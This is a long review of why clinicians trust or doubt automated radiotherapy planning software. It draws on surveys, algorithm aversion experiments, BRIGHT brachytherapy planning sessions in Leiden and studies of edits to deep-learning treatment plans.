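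If doubt comes mainly from unfamiliarity, it should fade with use. Sohn and colleagues similarly claim that clinicians come to trust AI by finding it useful in practice rather than by understanding how it works. They surveyed 80 people between July and November 2025, through a medical physics mailing list and at the annual meeting of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The respondents included 37 radiation oncologists and 30 physicists, and 68 of the 80 already used AI.

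Respondents' average trust rating was 3.55 on a six-point scale, almost exactly the midpoint. Those who trusted AI more also tended to report greater time savings (r = 0.57), a clearer idea of its intended use (r = 0.54) and a better understanding of it (r = 0.51). An r of 1 means that two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 means there is no such link.

These figures don't support the "rather than" in the claim. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the correlations, so understanding correlated with trust about as strongly as time saving did. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Saving time may lead people to trust the software, but people who already trust it probably check it less and so save more time. Someone enthusiastic about AI in general may also rate everything highly.

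Comparing users with non-users is a more direct test of whether using AI builds trust. Users reported more time saved, a clearer idea of what the software was for and a better fit with their workflow. They did not report more trust, and their understanding was no higher. This suggests that using AI does not reliably build trust.

The test is weak, however, because it included only 12 non-users. If their answers varied as much as those of the whole sample, a comparison of 68 people with 12 would usually fail to detect a true gap of half a point. Ten of the 12 also planned to adopt AI within a year, so they were not a sceptical group. People who had tried AI and given it up would also have counted as non-users, and their experience might have lowered their trust.

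The survey is even weaker evidence about plans, because it asked about AI as a whole, and far more of the users used it for contouring than for planning. Someone who has spent a year correcting good bladder outlines has learned little about whether to trust a dose distribution. Experience may still build trust, but showing this would require surveying the same people before and after they start using an automated planner.

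### What the algorithm aversion experiments found

Experience also includes seeing software make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how this affects people's willingness to rely on an algorithm. Their five experiments included 2,367 people, some young adults at a university laboratory and the rest online workers.

In the first experiment, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model had made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

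- One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and then the true results.
- One made its own predictions and saw how they turned out.
- One did both.
- One went straight to the next stage and saw nothing.

All participants then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

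The model predicted better than people did in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success and nearly twice as large when ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better.

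Seeing mistakes lowers people's confidence in a model more than their confidence in their own predictions. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

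High expectations may have made the disappointment worse. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly. A clinic that buys a planner on the promise of "optimal" plans could react similarly to the first poor one.

People chose the model more often when the alternative was another participant's predictions than when it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm when it threatens to replace their own judgement. That fits the worries of the Californian dosimetrists, but the suggestion rests on a comparison between separate experiments.

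Some participants rejected the model without having seen it fail, so seeing mistakes does not fully explain their doubt. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* notes that attitudes to algorithms form early and seem independent of how well the algorithm performs.

### How far this applies to clinicians

Participants in the experiments learned the right answer straight after each practice prediction. Clinicians planning radiotherapy never do, because a recurrence may take years to appear and nobody can know how the same patient would have fared under another plan. When clinicians see an automated planner "make a mistake", they are usually judging it against their own opinion of the right plan.

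The researchers, at least, also knew that the model in the experiments was better. A department installing a planner may not yet know whether its planner is better. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out that some scholars speak of algorithm aversion only when the algorithm recognisably offers the best result. Under that definition, a team that doubts a planner it hasn't tested isn't showing algorithm aversion.

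Participants also had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. A dosimetrist, by contrast, can usually change a plan. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. The AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of the advice by about half as much as an actual error did, while the less specialised doctors' ratings showed no significant difference. But the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses.

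Findings from other studies are mixed. In an endoscopy study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*). Experienced examiners were more reluctant to follow the AI, and they remained more confident than the others whether or not it was right. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), British family doctors gave the output of a validated cancer risk calculator the same weight, on average, as their own estimates.

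These studies all concern diagnosis or risk, where an answer can be right or wrong, and none tested treatment plans. Research on the general public also suggests that aversion to AI isn't a fixed trait. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the setting and was changing quickly. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't need a personal approach. Radiotherapy plans exist because each patient differs, so clinicians may think a personal approach is necessary even where the software adapts well to anatomy.

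### Why staff welcomed automatic contours

Staff at five English cancer centres reacted very differently to automation. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people who used AI to outline organs at risk or oversaw its use: nine clinical scientists, 15 radiographers and dosimetrists, and eight oncologists. Their centres had used the software for at least a year. All of them reported benefits, and when asked about losing the software, they expected serious consequences.

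One oncologist estimated that about three quarters of the software's outlines needed no changes, most of the rest needed a small correction and about 2% were useless. At one centre, where some patients lay face down for treatment, the software put the top of the thigh bone outside the body and swapped left and right. Most respondents to *Contouring in transition* who used such software also had to correct its outlines regularly. Only 11% said they could accept at least 80% of the outlines unchanged, yet 92% found the software helpful.

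Baeza and colleagues attribute the staff's welcome to how the work was divided. The software produced the first draft, a job most interviewees found tedious, and staff reviewed and corrected it before the oncologist approved it. Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard" of the task. Even the software's crude mistakes helped it gain acceptance, because they confirmed that it needed expert supervision. In King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026), Baeza says that professionals may accept AI more readily as a tool for experts than as a system that competes with them.

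The study included only leading centres that had kept the software for a year or more, so it would have missed any department that tried the software and gave it up. It is also stronger evidence that staff welcomed the drafts than that they trusted them, because staff who reviewed every outline could use software they didn't think reliable.

A draft brachytherapy plan is harder to correct than a draft contour. Baeza and colleagues note that staff could judge the contours by looking at them. Corrections to a contour are also local, so moving the bladder's edge on one slice doesn't change the rectum's contour. In brachytherapy, every dwell time contributes to the dose at every point. Shortening one to protect the bladder also lowers the dose to the target, and the planner then has to decide whether to make up the loss elsewhere.

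In the German-speaking survey, nearly 89% of users said the software saved time when outlining organs at risk. About 56% had a version that could also outline targets, which takes more judgement, but only 40% of that group said it saved them time on targets. Users may value automatic drafts less when a task needs more judgement, although the survey didn't ask why.

Contouring and planning also mean different things to the people who do them. One English oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps." A radiographer wanted to use the half hour saved on contouring to perfect the treatment plan, which is the work an automated planner takes over. A department's enthusiasm for contouring software is therefore little reason to expect it to welcome planning software.

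A department can learn what kind of doubt its staff have if they record why they change or reject each plan. A count of adjustments alone, like the one in the breast cancer study by Bakx and colleagues, doesn't show whether staff were correcting a fault or following a habit. A colleague can check a reason like "too much dose beside the sigmoid", but "we don't usually do it like this" needs a follow-up conversation, because there may be an aim behind it that nobody has written down. If a dosimetrist wants to keep optimising plans, a better optimiser won't change that, and the department has to decide how to divide the work.

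## What clinicians learn by trying manual alternatives

A reviewer who dislikes something in an automated plan can test the objection most directly by changing the plan and looking at the new doses. A planning team in Leiden did this while Dickhoff and colleagues were testing BRIGHT's interface for cervical cancer. The team criticised some of the planner's choices and tried its usual corrections, but accepted the plan when these failed to give the result it wanted. Dickhoff and colleagues suggest that trying such changes helps people trust automated plans.

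Trying a manual change gives clinicians both information about the plan and a say in it. Experiments on algorithm aversion show that having a say can by itself make people more willing to use an algorithm.

### Ten past patients, planned again

The ten patients had each received four sessions of brachytherapy in Leiden in 2023 or 2024. The researchers used only each patient's first session, to include more patients. Leiden often gives three sessions instead of four when the applicator and needles sit well, so these patients were probably harder to plan for than average.

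A radiation oncologist, a medical physicist and a radiation therapy technologist planned each treatment together, as they would in the clinic. They read the notes from the patient's first consultation and looked at a drawing of the tumour's extent. BRIGHT then produced a set of plans without using any information from the plan the patient had received, and the team chose one. They exported it to Oncentra, the planning system they already used, where they could change it by hand. Each session lasted an hour at most.

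The team's plan met every EMBRACE-II aim in nine of the ten patients. In four of those nine, the plan used in treatment had missed at least one aim. The team spent a median of 8.5 minutes in BRIGHT and 8 in Oncentra. The clinical notes influenced the team's choice in four patients. For example, a large remaining tumour could be a reason to pick a plan with more coverage.

### What the team changed by hand

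The team tried manual changes in seven patients and judged them necessary in three, even though those three plans already met the protocol's aims. Its reasons included too little dose in the lowest slices, slightly too much source time at the top of the applicator, and high doses from the needles that the team would rather have delivered from the applicator.

In the other four patients, most of the changes concerned the ovoids, the parts of the applicator that rest against the cervix, and the team decided these changes were unnecessary. For one of these patients, the team thought from BRIGHT's screen that the plan needed correcting, but changed its mind when it saw the same plan in Oncentra, without a correction having failed. The team may have found the dose easier to read on a display it used every day.

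Manual changes sometimes made plans worse. In one patient, the team had used BRIGHT's re-optimisation to shorten particular stops, but its later edits in Oncentra undid the improvement. The team still chose the edited plan. Dickhoff and colleagues also report that the edits made the plan's scores considerably worse in one patient.

For five patients, the team compared two plans side by side in BRIGHT, and these included all three patients whose plans it did not adjust in Oncentra. The comparison may have answered questions that the team would otherwise have explored in Oncentra. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce the same overlap about one time in twelve.

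### Why a manual change has a price

Plan A for the invented patient described earlier gave the target 92 Gy against an aim of 90, the bladder 78 Gy against a limit of 80, and the sigmoid 69 Gy against a limit of 70. Suppose a doctor thinks 78 Gy is too much for this bladder.

1. The doctor shortens a stop near the bladder. The bladder falls to 76 Gy, but the target also falls, to 90.5.
2. To bring the target back to 92 Gy, the doctor lengthens a stop on the other side. That stop lies closer to the sigmoid, which rises to 70 Gy.

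The bladder now receives 2 Gy less and the target receives the same dose as before. But the sigmoid dose has risen to its limit, so the sparing index has dropped from +1 to 0 while the coverage index is still +2. On BRIGHT's scores, plan A dominates the edited plan.

Editing any Pareto-optimal plan by hand can at best trade one objective for another or leave all the scores unchanged. The edited plan is just another set of dwell times, so if it improved one objective without worsening another, the original would not have been Pareto-optimal.

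Dickhoff and colleagues argue from this that any manual adjustment takes a plan off the Pareto front. That is slightly too strong, because quite different plans can have the same scores. BRIGHT's front is also approximate, so a lucky edit could improve a plan a little.

This probably explains why the Leiden team's habits worked poorly. Nobody has optimised the standard dwell times that manual planning starts from, so a sensible correction often improves one dose without making the others much worse. BRIGHT has already made such improvements for the aims it was given, so a similar correction now has a visible downside, which the planner discovers by trying it.

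A failed correction shows only that one clinician's change, made in a few minutes, did not give the result they wanted. A change that nobody tried might still produce a better plan.

### When the change is right anyway

Trying an edit shows how much it worsens the plan on the stated objectives, but those objectives can omit a risk. In one of the ten patients, BRIGHT's plan delivered a high dose from a needle close to the sigmoid. The three-person team had approved the plan, but some of the oncologists who later reviewed it objected. The sigmoid moves, and a clinic may use the same plan for several sessions, but BRIGHT calculates the sigmoid dose only for the position on the scan.

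In a rough example with invented figures, the needle's stop is 10 mm from the wall of the sigmoid and the applicator's stops are 30 mm away, assuming that dose falls with the square of the distance. In the optimised plan, the wall gets 2.0 Gy per session from the needle and 2.2 Gy from the applicator. A physicist then moves most of the source time from the needle to the applicator, and the wall gets 0.5 Gy from the needle and 3.9 Gy from the applicator.

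| Position of the sigmoid | Dose per session, optimised plan | Dose per session, edited plan |
|---|---|---|
| As on the scan | 4.2 Gy | 4.4 Gy |
| 3 mm closer | 6.8 Gy | 5.8 Gy |
| 3 mm further away | 3.0 Gy | 3.5 Gy |

The edited plan gives the bowel a lower average dose when the bowel moves 3 mm closer or 3 mm away (4.7 Gy against 4.9 Gy for the unedited plan), although the edit looks like a small mistake on the scan. It gives 1 Gy less than the unedited plan if the bowel moves closer and 0.5 Gy more if it moves away. Close to a source, the dose rises faster as the bowel approaches than it falls as the bowel moves away, so movement raises the average dose more in a plan that relies on a nearby needle.

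Instead of making this change by hand, the physicist can have BRIGHT re-optimise the plan with a lower time limit for the needle's stop. BRIGHT then searches for the best plan within that limit, whereas a planner editing by hand accepts the first plan they reach. But re-optimising isn't always easier to control. In another patient, the Leiden team raised the limit on needle time to reduce the dose from one part of the applicator, and got longer stops at needle positions where it didn't want them.

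All three members of the team still wanted to be able to change single dwell times inside BRIGHT. Dickhoff and colleagues resist this, partly because no study has proved that manual adjustments improve outcomes. The clinical studies they cite relate the protocol's dose measures to tumour control and side effects, so these studies are little help in judging a risk that the measures don't capture, such as a needle beside a moving bowel.

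### Four oncologists compare the plans

Five weeks after the last planning session, four radiation oncologists began comparing the team's plans with the ones used to treat the patients. They worked separately and did not know which plan was which. For each patient, they judged the dose numbers, then the dose on the scan, and then said which plan they would use. They disagreed about five of the ten patients and met to settle those.

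The oncologists preferred the team's BRIGHT plan for eight of the ten patients and considered the difference clinically relevant in four of those eight. They preferred the original plan for the other two, but did not consider the difference clinically relevant. This is a good result for BRIGHT, though random choices would favor it for eight or more of ten patients about 5% of the time.

The oncologists judged plans that three people had made with BRIGHT, including any manual edits they had kept. The comparison therefore can't show whether the edits helped, because the oncologists didn't compare each plan before and after editing.

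When asked about each plan separately, the oncologists called the BRIGHT plans clinically acceptable in 37 of 40 judgements and the original plans in 30 of 40. All ten original plans had been used to treat patients, so the oncologists may have judged them more harshly after seeing what BRIGHT could do. Another possible reason is that most of the oncologists were judging plans other people had made.

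One of the two patients for whom they preferred the original plan had a large remaining tumour of 31.8 cubic centimetres. The original gave the target a D90 of 92.7 Gy, compared with 90.7 Gy in the team's plan. BRIGHT's set contained a plan that beat the original on every aim. The team could have reached it in a few clicks, but it worked on the details of its own plan instead of moving further towards the high-coverage end. This was the same patient for whom re-optimising had put the needle time in the wrong places.

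### Nobody measured trust

The evidence that trying alternatives built trust comes from a short passage in the paper's discussion. After its corrections failed, the team said it had needed some time before agreeing with BRIGHT. The researchers recorded every session's screen and sound, but they don't report how often this happened, which corrections failed, or whether the team checked later plans any less. The questionnaires asked whether users felt confident using the system, which mostly concerns their ability to operate it.

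The three users had also tried an earlier version of BRIGHT while the developers were tuning it on ten other patients, and their usability ratings rose between the two rounds. That could be because the users had become used to the software or because the developers had fixed what they complained about. BRIGHT's developers ran the study, with funding from Elekta and the Dutch Cancer Society.

On a standard usability scale where 68 is average and 100 is perfect, the oncologist gave BRIGHT 87.5, the physicist 85 and the technologist 77.5. In Leiden, technologists would otherwise make these plans by hand, and Dickhoff and colleagues wonder whether losing some of that work explains the lower score. Some staff had told them that choosing from a set of plans might be less enjoyable than building one. This fits what the Californian dosimetrists said about optimisation, but the Leiden scores add very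 little to it because they come from one person per profession, and the ten-point gap between the technologist and the oncologist amounts to a one-step difference on four of ten questions. The technologist agreed as strongly as the oncologist that they would like to use BRIGHT frequently.

### A small say in a forecast

The 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues show how much difference it can make to let people change an algorithm's output. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the maths test scores of 20 real high-school students from nine facts about each, and earned larger bonuses for more accurate predictions. A statistical model had made the same predictions, and the researchers told participants that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement. The second experiment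 repeated the task with 816 online workers and tighter limits on changing the model's predictions.

| What participants could change if they chose the model | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Ten of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
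| Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, although a change of 2 can hardly correct a model that is typically off by 17.5. Those allowed to adjust by 2 percentiles changed the predictions by only 1.3 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result and care little about how much.

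In both experiments, participants chose the model before adjusting anything, so their choice could not have been based on what they learned by adjusting. The effect also occurred with human predictions. In a further study, permission to make small changes raised the share of people who chose a model's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

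The third experiment came closer to measuring learning. The researchers assigned 818 people to use the model's predictions unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. After ten predictions and feedback on their accuracy, everyone chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the predictions, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it that way. Those who had been able to adjust also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves.

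Part of the explanation may be that people learned from their adjustments that the model was better than they were. But the group without adjustments made no predictions of its own in the first round, so it got no feedback on its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left its members overconfident in their own judgement.

In an earlier working paper on the same research, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that only people who had to accept the model unchanged lost satisfaction and confidence after seeing its errors. They moved those ratings to a supplement in the published version because participants had also seen two other methods before giving them, so the feedback might not have caused the difference.

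Letting people adjust the model's estimates improved results overall, because those who rejected the model did much worse. In the second round of the third experiment, people who chose to adjust the estimates by up to 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average. Those who used its estimates unchanged were wrong by 18.2, so limited adjustment made little difference to accuracy. The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment.

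Whether this carries over to treatment plans depends on what clinicians know that the software doesn't. The participants had the same nine facts as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues in which experts often had extra information. The experts' large changes to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors, while their small ones were mostly unnecessary. An oncologist who knows that the bowel moves is in a similar position, and a cap that allowed only small changes would prevent her from making a large correction for it.

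### How to tell learning from a sense of control

The Leiden team could change any plan and could also see what each change did, so its acceptance of BRIGHT's choices could have come from either. An experiment could separate the two by asking clinicians to review automated plans for past patients under four conditions, with each clinician assigned to one at random:

| | Changes count towards the final plan | Changes don't count |
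|---|---|---|
| **Clinician sees the new dose after each change** | Ordinary editing | Practice copy, discarded afterwards |
| **Clinician doesn't see the new dose** | Small changes, with the dose hidden until after the decision | Accept or reject only |

The researchers would also have to include some deliberately flawed plans, such as ones with a misplaced needle or a needlessly high rectum dose. Without them, any rise in acceptance would look like success, whatever its cause.

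If trying changes teaches people about plans, the clinicians who see the new doses should get better at telling sound plans from flawed ones, even when their changes don't count. If a sense of control is what matters, the clinicians whose changes count should accept more plans, including flawed ones. Asking everyone to predict each change's effect on the target and the nearest organ before making it would also help, because predictions that improved from patient to patient would be direct evidence of learning. A department could collect these predictions during ordinary training, without running the whole experiment.

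The two effects probably occur together, but they have different consequences for patients. Learning moves a team towards calibrated trust, while a sense of control makes it more willing to accept the software. That willingness was useful in the 2018 experiments because the model was better than the participants. With poor planning software, it would make a bad plan easier to approve.

### Edits to plans that already passed

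Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues (2023) tracked edits to treatment plans in daily practice in *Evaluation of a clinically introduced deep learning model for radiotherapy treatment planning*. They examined plans for the first 50 patients after their hospital in Eindhoven introduced deep-learning planning software for left-sided breast cancer in May 2022. Planners could change the software's plan even if it met all the hospital's goals.

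The dispute over this study concerns the 13 plans that planners edited although they already met every goal. Bakx and colleagues regenerated the original plans and compared their doses with those of the edited plans. The edits lowered the highest dose in the target by 0.3 Gy on average and changed the mean doses to the heart and lungs by no more than 0.02 Gy. Bakx and colleagues conclude that these edits were not clinically relevant.

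Another 13 plans missed at least one goal, and small edits fixed six of them. A seventh improved, but the heart dose stayed above its limit. For the remaining six patients, the planners started again by hand because none of the automated plans gave the target enough dose. Four of these six were among the only five patients treated with a higher beam energy, which the hospital used for larger breasts. The planners were therefore right to reject the automated plans for a recognisable group of patients, although many of their small edits to other plans achieved little.

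The planners did not learn from making those small edits that the edits were unnecessary. They could see the hot spot shrink and may have taken that as confirmation that the edit was worthwhile. They had no comparison with the doses that mattered more, which is why Bakx and colleagues recommend showing planners these results. An edit that achieves its small purpose can strengthen the habit of editing, whereas the corrections in Leiden failed visibly, which can weaken it.

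Bakx and colleagues judged the plans by dose and did not ask doctors to compare them blind. They also had a research grant from RaySearch, which developed the model. But a newer study, *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (2026), found something similar with a different treatment in 78 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat. Manual refinement increased the share of plans that met every goal and significantly lowered the predicted risk of side effects, but the average reduction in risk was small and probably not clinically relevant.

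A hospital can also use repeated failures to fix the planner itself, so that clinicians don't have to correct the same fault in each patient's plan. In *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning* (2025), also on left-sided breast cancer, the software at its initial settings produced fewer plans that met the goals than ordinary planning did. The software matched ordinary planning after the researchers adjusted the settings using data from patients at four hospitals.

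### Physicians at the sliders

Clinicians can also explore alternatives without editing a finished plan. Müller, Shih and colleagues had doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital plan external beam treatment for 12 past patients with brain tumours and 10 whose prostate had been removed (*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, 2017). The software calculated a set of Pareto-optimal plans for each patient and gave the doctor a slider for each objective, about nine for prostate patients and 15 for brain tumours. Moving a slider blended the plans and immediately updated the dose on the screen.

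The doctors' remarks suggest that they were learning. One found it "interesting how this dose increases while the other one decreases". Doctors usually see a plan only when a dosimetrist presents it for approval, after making most of the compromises. With the sliders, they worked through the compromises themselves. The prostate sessions also became shorter, averaging 13 minutes for the first half of the patients and 7 for the second, so they at least learned to use the tool.

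Two weeks later, the same doctors compared their own plans blind with those dosimetrists had made for treatment. They preferred their own for five patients and the dosimetrists' for 12, and had no preference for the other five. They considered all the plans acceptable. A second doctor, who had not planned any of the prostate cases, preferred the slider plans for five of them and the dosimetrists' plans for three.

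The differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that people prefer plans they steered themselves. Müller and colleagues attribute the result to experienced dosimetrists who knew what these doctors wanted, and to the doctors' minimal training with the sliders. The doctors chose without knowing which plan was theirs, so any pleasure they took in having control could not influence the choice.

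In one brain tumour case, the doctor gave the target more dose but exceeded a firm limit for the brainstem, which dosimetrists usually respect. In the blinded comparison, the same doctor wanted something halfway between the two plans. Even a doctor who has explored the trade-off may still be unsure of the right answer. Müller and colleagues didn't test whether the experience changed how the doctors later reviewed other people's plans.

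### How much intervention should a planner invite?

The debate between Cardenas and Harms centers on this question, though they agree on more than its motion suggests. Both want clinicians to approve every plan, and Cardenas co-authored one of the studies that Harms cites. They disagree about how often clinicians should have to work on a plan before approving it.

Cardenas has the stronger evidence on plan quality. Hansen and colleagues had doctors choose blind between manual and automated plans for 30 head and neck patients. The doctors chose the automated plan 29 times, and automation cut the planner's active working time from 64 minutes to about half that. In a study by Olanrewaju and colleagues, reviewers judged 88% of automated plans and 78% of the delivered plans usable without changes. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* reports that physicians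 preferred automated head and neck plans in most comparisons. Cardenas argues that this evidence probably understates what newer software can do, because much of it comes from older systems.

He also doubts that clinicians' requests for changes are consistent enough to justify designing planners around them. In a study by Gronberg and colleagues, three physicians marked the organs whose dose they wanted improved, and for 83% of the organs marked, only one physician had done so. Many requests may reflect personal taste, or each physician may notice problems the others miss, which would be an argument for more reviewers.

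Harms relies on a study at his previous hospital, where knowledge-based plans made without human input were about as good as manual ones. Plans were better than manual ones when planners intervened during the optimisation. This resembles re-optimising in BRIGHT, since the planner changes the objectives and the software still searches for the plan. The study therefore provides little evidence about changing a finished plan by hand. In Harms's example of a lung patient with scarred lungs, the planner also shifts the priorities towards healthy lung before the software looks for a plan.

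Harms also expects people who look for ways to improve a plan to examine it more closely than people who only have to approve it. He worries that staff will blame the algorithm for mistakes in plans they had no part in making, and he warns that physicians have liked AI plans somewhat less in clinical use than in earlier tests. Cardenas answers that planning systems are hard to trust because they need so much tuning, and that staff can instead train on known failures. He accepts that without careful testing and monitoring, automation would spread mistakes faster.

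Neither of them cites a study of whether planners who stop editing become worse at spotting bad plans, though their disagreement largely depends on that. *AI‐assisted VMAT planning incorporating deep learning‐based dose prediction* (2026), on head and neck cancer, agrees with Harms and warns that clinical judgement could deteriorate under full automation. Its software leaves planners a "margin for intervention", which the paper presents as an advantage because they can revise an unsatisfactory plan in another 15 to 30 minutes. If the worry about skills is justified, a department could have its staff practise on past patients' plans, where an unhelpful edit harms nobody. They would learn the drawbacks of their corrections without adding variation to the plans that patients receive.

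*Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* (2026) proposes that clinicians tell the software in ordinary language what to change, and that the software operate the planning system and return a new plan for approval. A doctor could then ask for less dose from the needle beside the sigmoid and see the effect on the target without going through a dosimetrist. Clinicians may learn less from asking for a change than from making it themselves, but they could try many more changes in the time available.

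## Unusual anatomy and difficult cases

The Leiden team took some time to agree with BRIGHT, and Dickhoff and colleagues suspect that users hesitate most over unusual cases. Their examples are a tumour of unusual size or position and a badly placed applicator, such as one whose ovoids sit too low to line up with the cervix.

Clinicians have several reasons to hesitate over a plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. They have treated few similar patients, so they have little to compare the plan with. The plan also looks odd because an unusual arrangement of tumour and organs needs an unusual dose distribution. And the software may be less reliable if its developers built and tested it on ordinary patients. A reviewer may find it hard to tell whether a strange-looking plan is a software error or what the patient needs.

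In apparent contrast, all three people who used BRIGHT in Leiden said it gave them a much faster start than manual planning, especially for extensive tumours that need many needles. This is plausible, because every extra needle adds dwell times that someone would otherwise set by hand. But a user can welcome the speed and still check the plan closely. The study also couldn't test how the team would treat very unusual patients, because two technologists had checked the scans beforehand to exclude outliers.

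### When no good plan exists

Even a good planning system can produce a plan that misses its aims when the patient's anatomy is difficult. Dickhoff and colleagues ran BRIGHT on 269 past treatment sessions and found some in which its most balanced plan missed an EMBRACE-II aim. They attribute this to the position of the applicator relative to the tumour and the organs. In all of these sessions, the plan used in treatment had also missed at least one aim. In a subset of 81 sessions, BRIGHT's plans met the protocol's looser limits in all 81, and the plans used in treatment met them in 72.

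If a team had rejected BRIGHT's plan for one of these patients and started again by hand, the new plan would probably have been worse by the protocol's measures. An empty Golden Corner reflects the implant more than the software, and the team can respond at the next procedure by placing the applicator differently or adding needles.

A familiar-looking plan can be the wrong one, as it was for one patient in the same study. The canal through her cervix and uterus didn't run through the middle of the tumour, so a needle was better placed than the applicator to deliver the main dose. A version of BRIGHT that forces a pear-shaped dose around the applicator gave up to 28 Gy, 400% of the prescribed 7 Gy, around the applicator's upper part, where nobody had drawn a target. The team preferred the plan from another version, which required only that the high-dose region be connected and so could place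 it in the tumour. For patients with a central tumour and a well-placed implant, the two versions gave similar plans.

### Planners that learn from past patients

Planning software that predicts dose from earlier plans has to extrapolate when no earlier patient was similar. Suppose a model has learned from bladders of 100 to 300 ml that the average bladder dose falls by 1 Gy for every extra 20 ml. For a bladder of 600 ml, it would predict a dose 15 Gy lower than for one of 300 ml, although the real effect might level off well before 600 ml. If it did, the optimiser would be working towards an impossible goal and might underdose the target to get closer to it.

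Large training sets can still contain few examples of rare disease sites. *A universal framework for IMRT dose prediction* (2026) describes a model for 25 disease sites that used data from 871 patients. Prostate, liver and brain cases made up more than half of the data, while rare sites such as the eye and bile duct each made up less than 3%, or at most 26 patients.

Including unusual patients can also make a model worse for other patients. *An Ensemble Approach to Knowledge-Based Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Planning* (2018) explains that the usual fitting method squares each error, so a patient three times as far from the general pattern counts nine times as much in the fit. Developers therefore often remove such patients. In *Implementation and Dosimetric Evaluation of a Knowledge‐Based IMRT Model*, Senkesen, Ispir and colleagues (2026) started with 60 plans for left-sided breast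 cancer and excluded 15 that didn't fit. They put the excluded cases into their validation group of 20, which made it a harder test than usual.

Other developers leave unusual patients out of their studies. *Quantitative Evaluation of a Fully Automated Planning Solution* (2024) describes a prostate planner whose developers excluded patients with prostheses, large hernias or other major abnormalities. The two hospitals in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (2024) also excluded men with hip prostheses. A clinic can't apply the success rates from such studies to the kinds of patients those studies excluded.

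Whether a patient is unusual depends on which patients the model was trained on. Some women with cervical cancer have surgery to move their ovaries away from the radiation, which leaves the ovaries in positions a standard model wasn't trained on. *Ovarian dose prediction after ovarian transposition in cervical cancer* (2026) describes models built for these patients. Their average errors were 0.8 to 0.9 Gy for a prescription of 45 Gy, about the same as the smallest errors reported for organs in their normal place.

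A later optimisation step may also make up for a poor dose prediction. *Evaluation of deliverable artificial intelligence-based automated volumetric arc radiation therapy planning* (2025) describes a planner for pelvic treatment that prioritises target coverage over the predicted dose. The researchers tested it on three patients whose targets included groin lymph nodes. All three plans met the dose limits, and a radiation oncologist rated them acceptable. But a planner that failed on a third of such patients would still have about a 30% chance of succeeding on all three.

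### Optimisers take contours and aims literally

BRIGHT doesn't use a library of past patients, so it doesn't need a new patient to resemble earlier ones. But it depends on the contours, which are often least certain in unusual patients. Dickhoff and colleagues point out that an oncologist who disagrees with part of a contour may leave it as drawn and give that part less weight when judging the plan, whereas the optimiser treats every part of the contour as equally certain.

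Small contour errors matter most close to a source. If the bladder wall is 10 mm from a stop but the contour puts it at 12 mm, the wall receives about 44% more dose from that stop than the plan shows. An optimiser can make this worse, because it raises the tumour dose as far as the organ limits seem to allow.

Contouring errors can also make a sound plan look bad. In *Evaluation of a prostate SBRT planning workflow using auto‐segmentation and knowledge‐based planning*, Jones, Luca and colleagues (2025) report that one plan exceeded its rectal dose limit because the contouring software had drawn the rectum too large. When they recalculated the dose on the clinical contours, the plan was acceptable.

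Even a perfect contour describes the organ only at the time of the scan. The needle beside the moving sigmoid in Leiden was one example, and very full bladders are another. *Development and evaluation of deep learning models* (2025) describes software that estimates the bladder dose from MRI images taken during irradiation. In some sessions, the organs moved so much that the dose estimated from a single scan was far from the true dose. The software was least accurate for very full bladders, where small movements changed the dose a lot.

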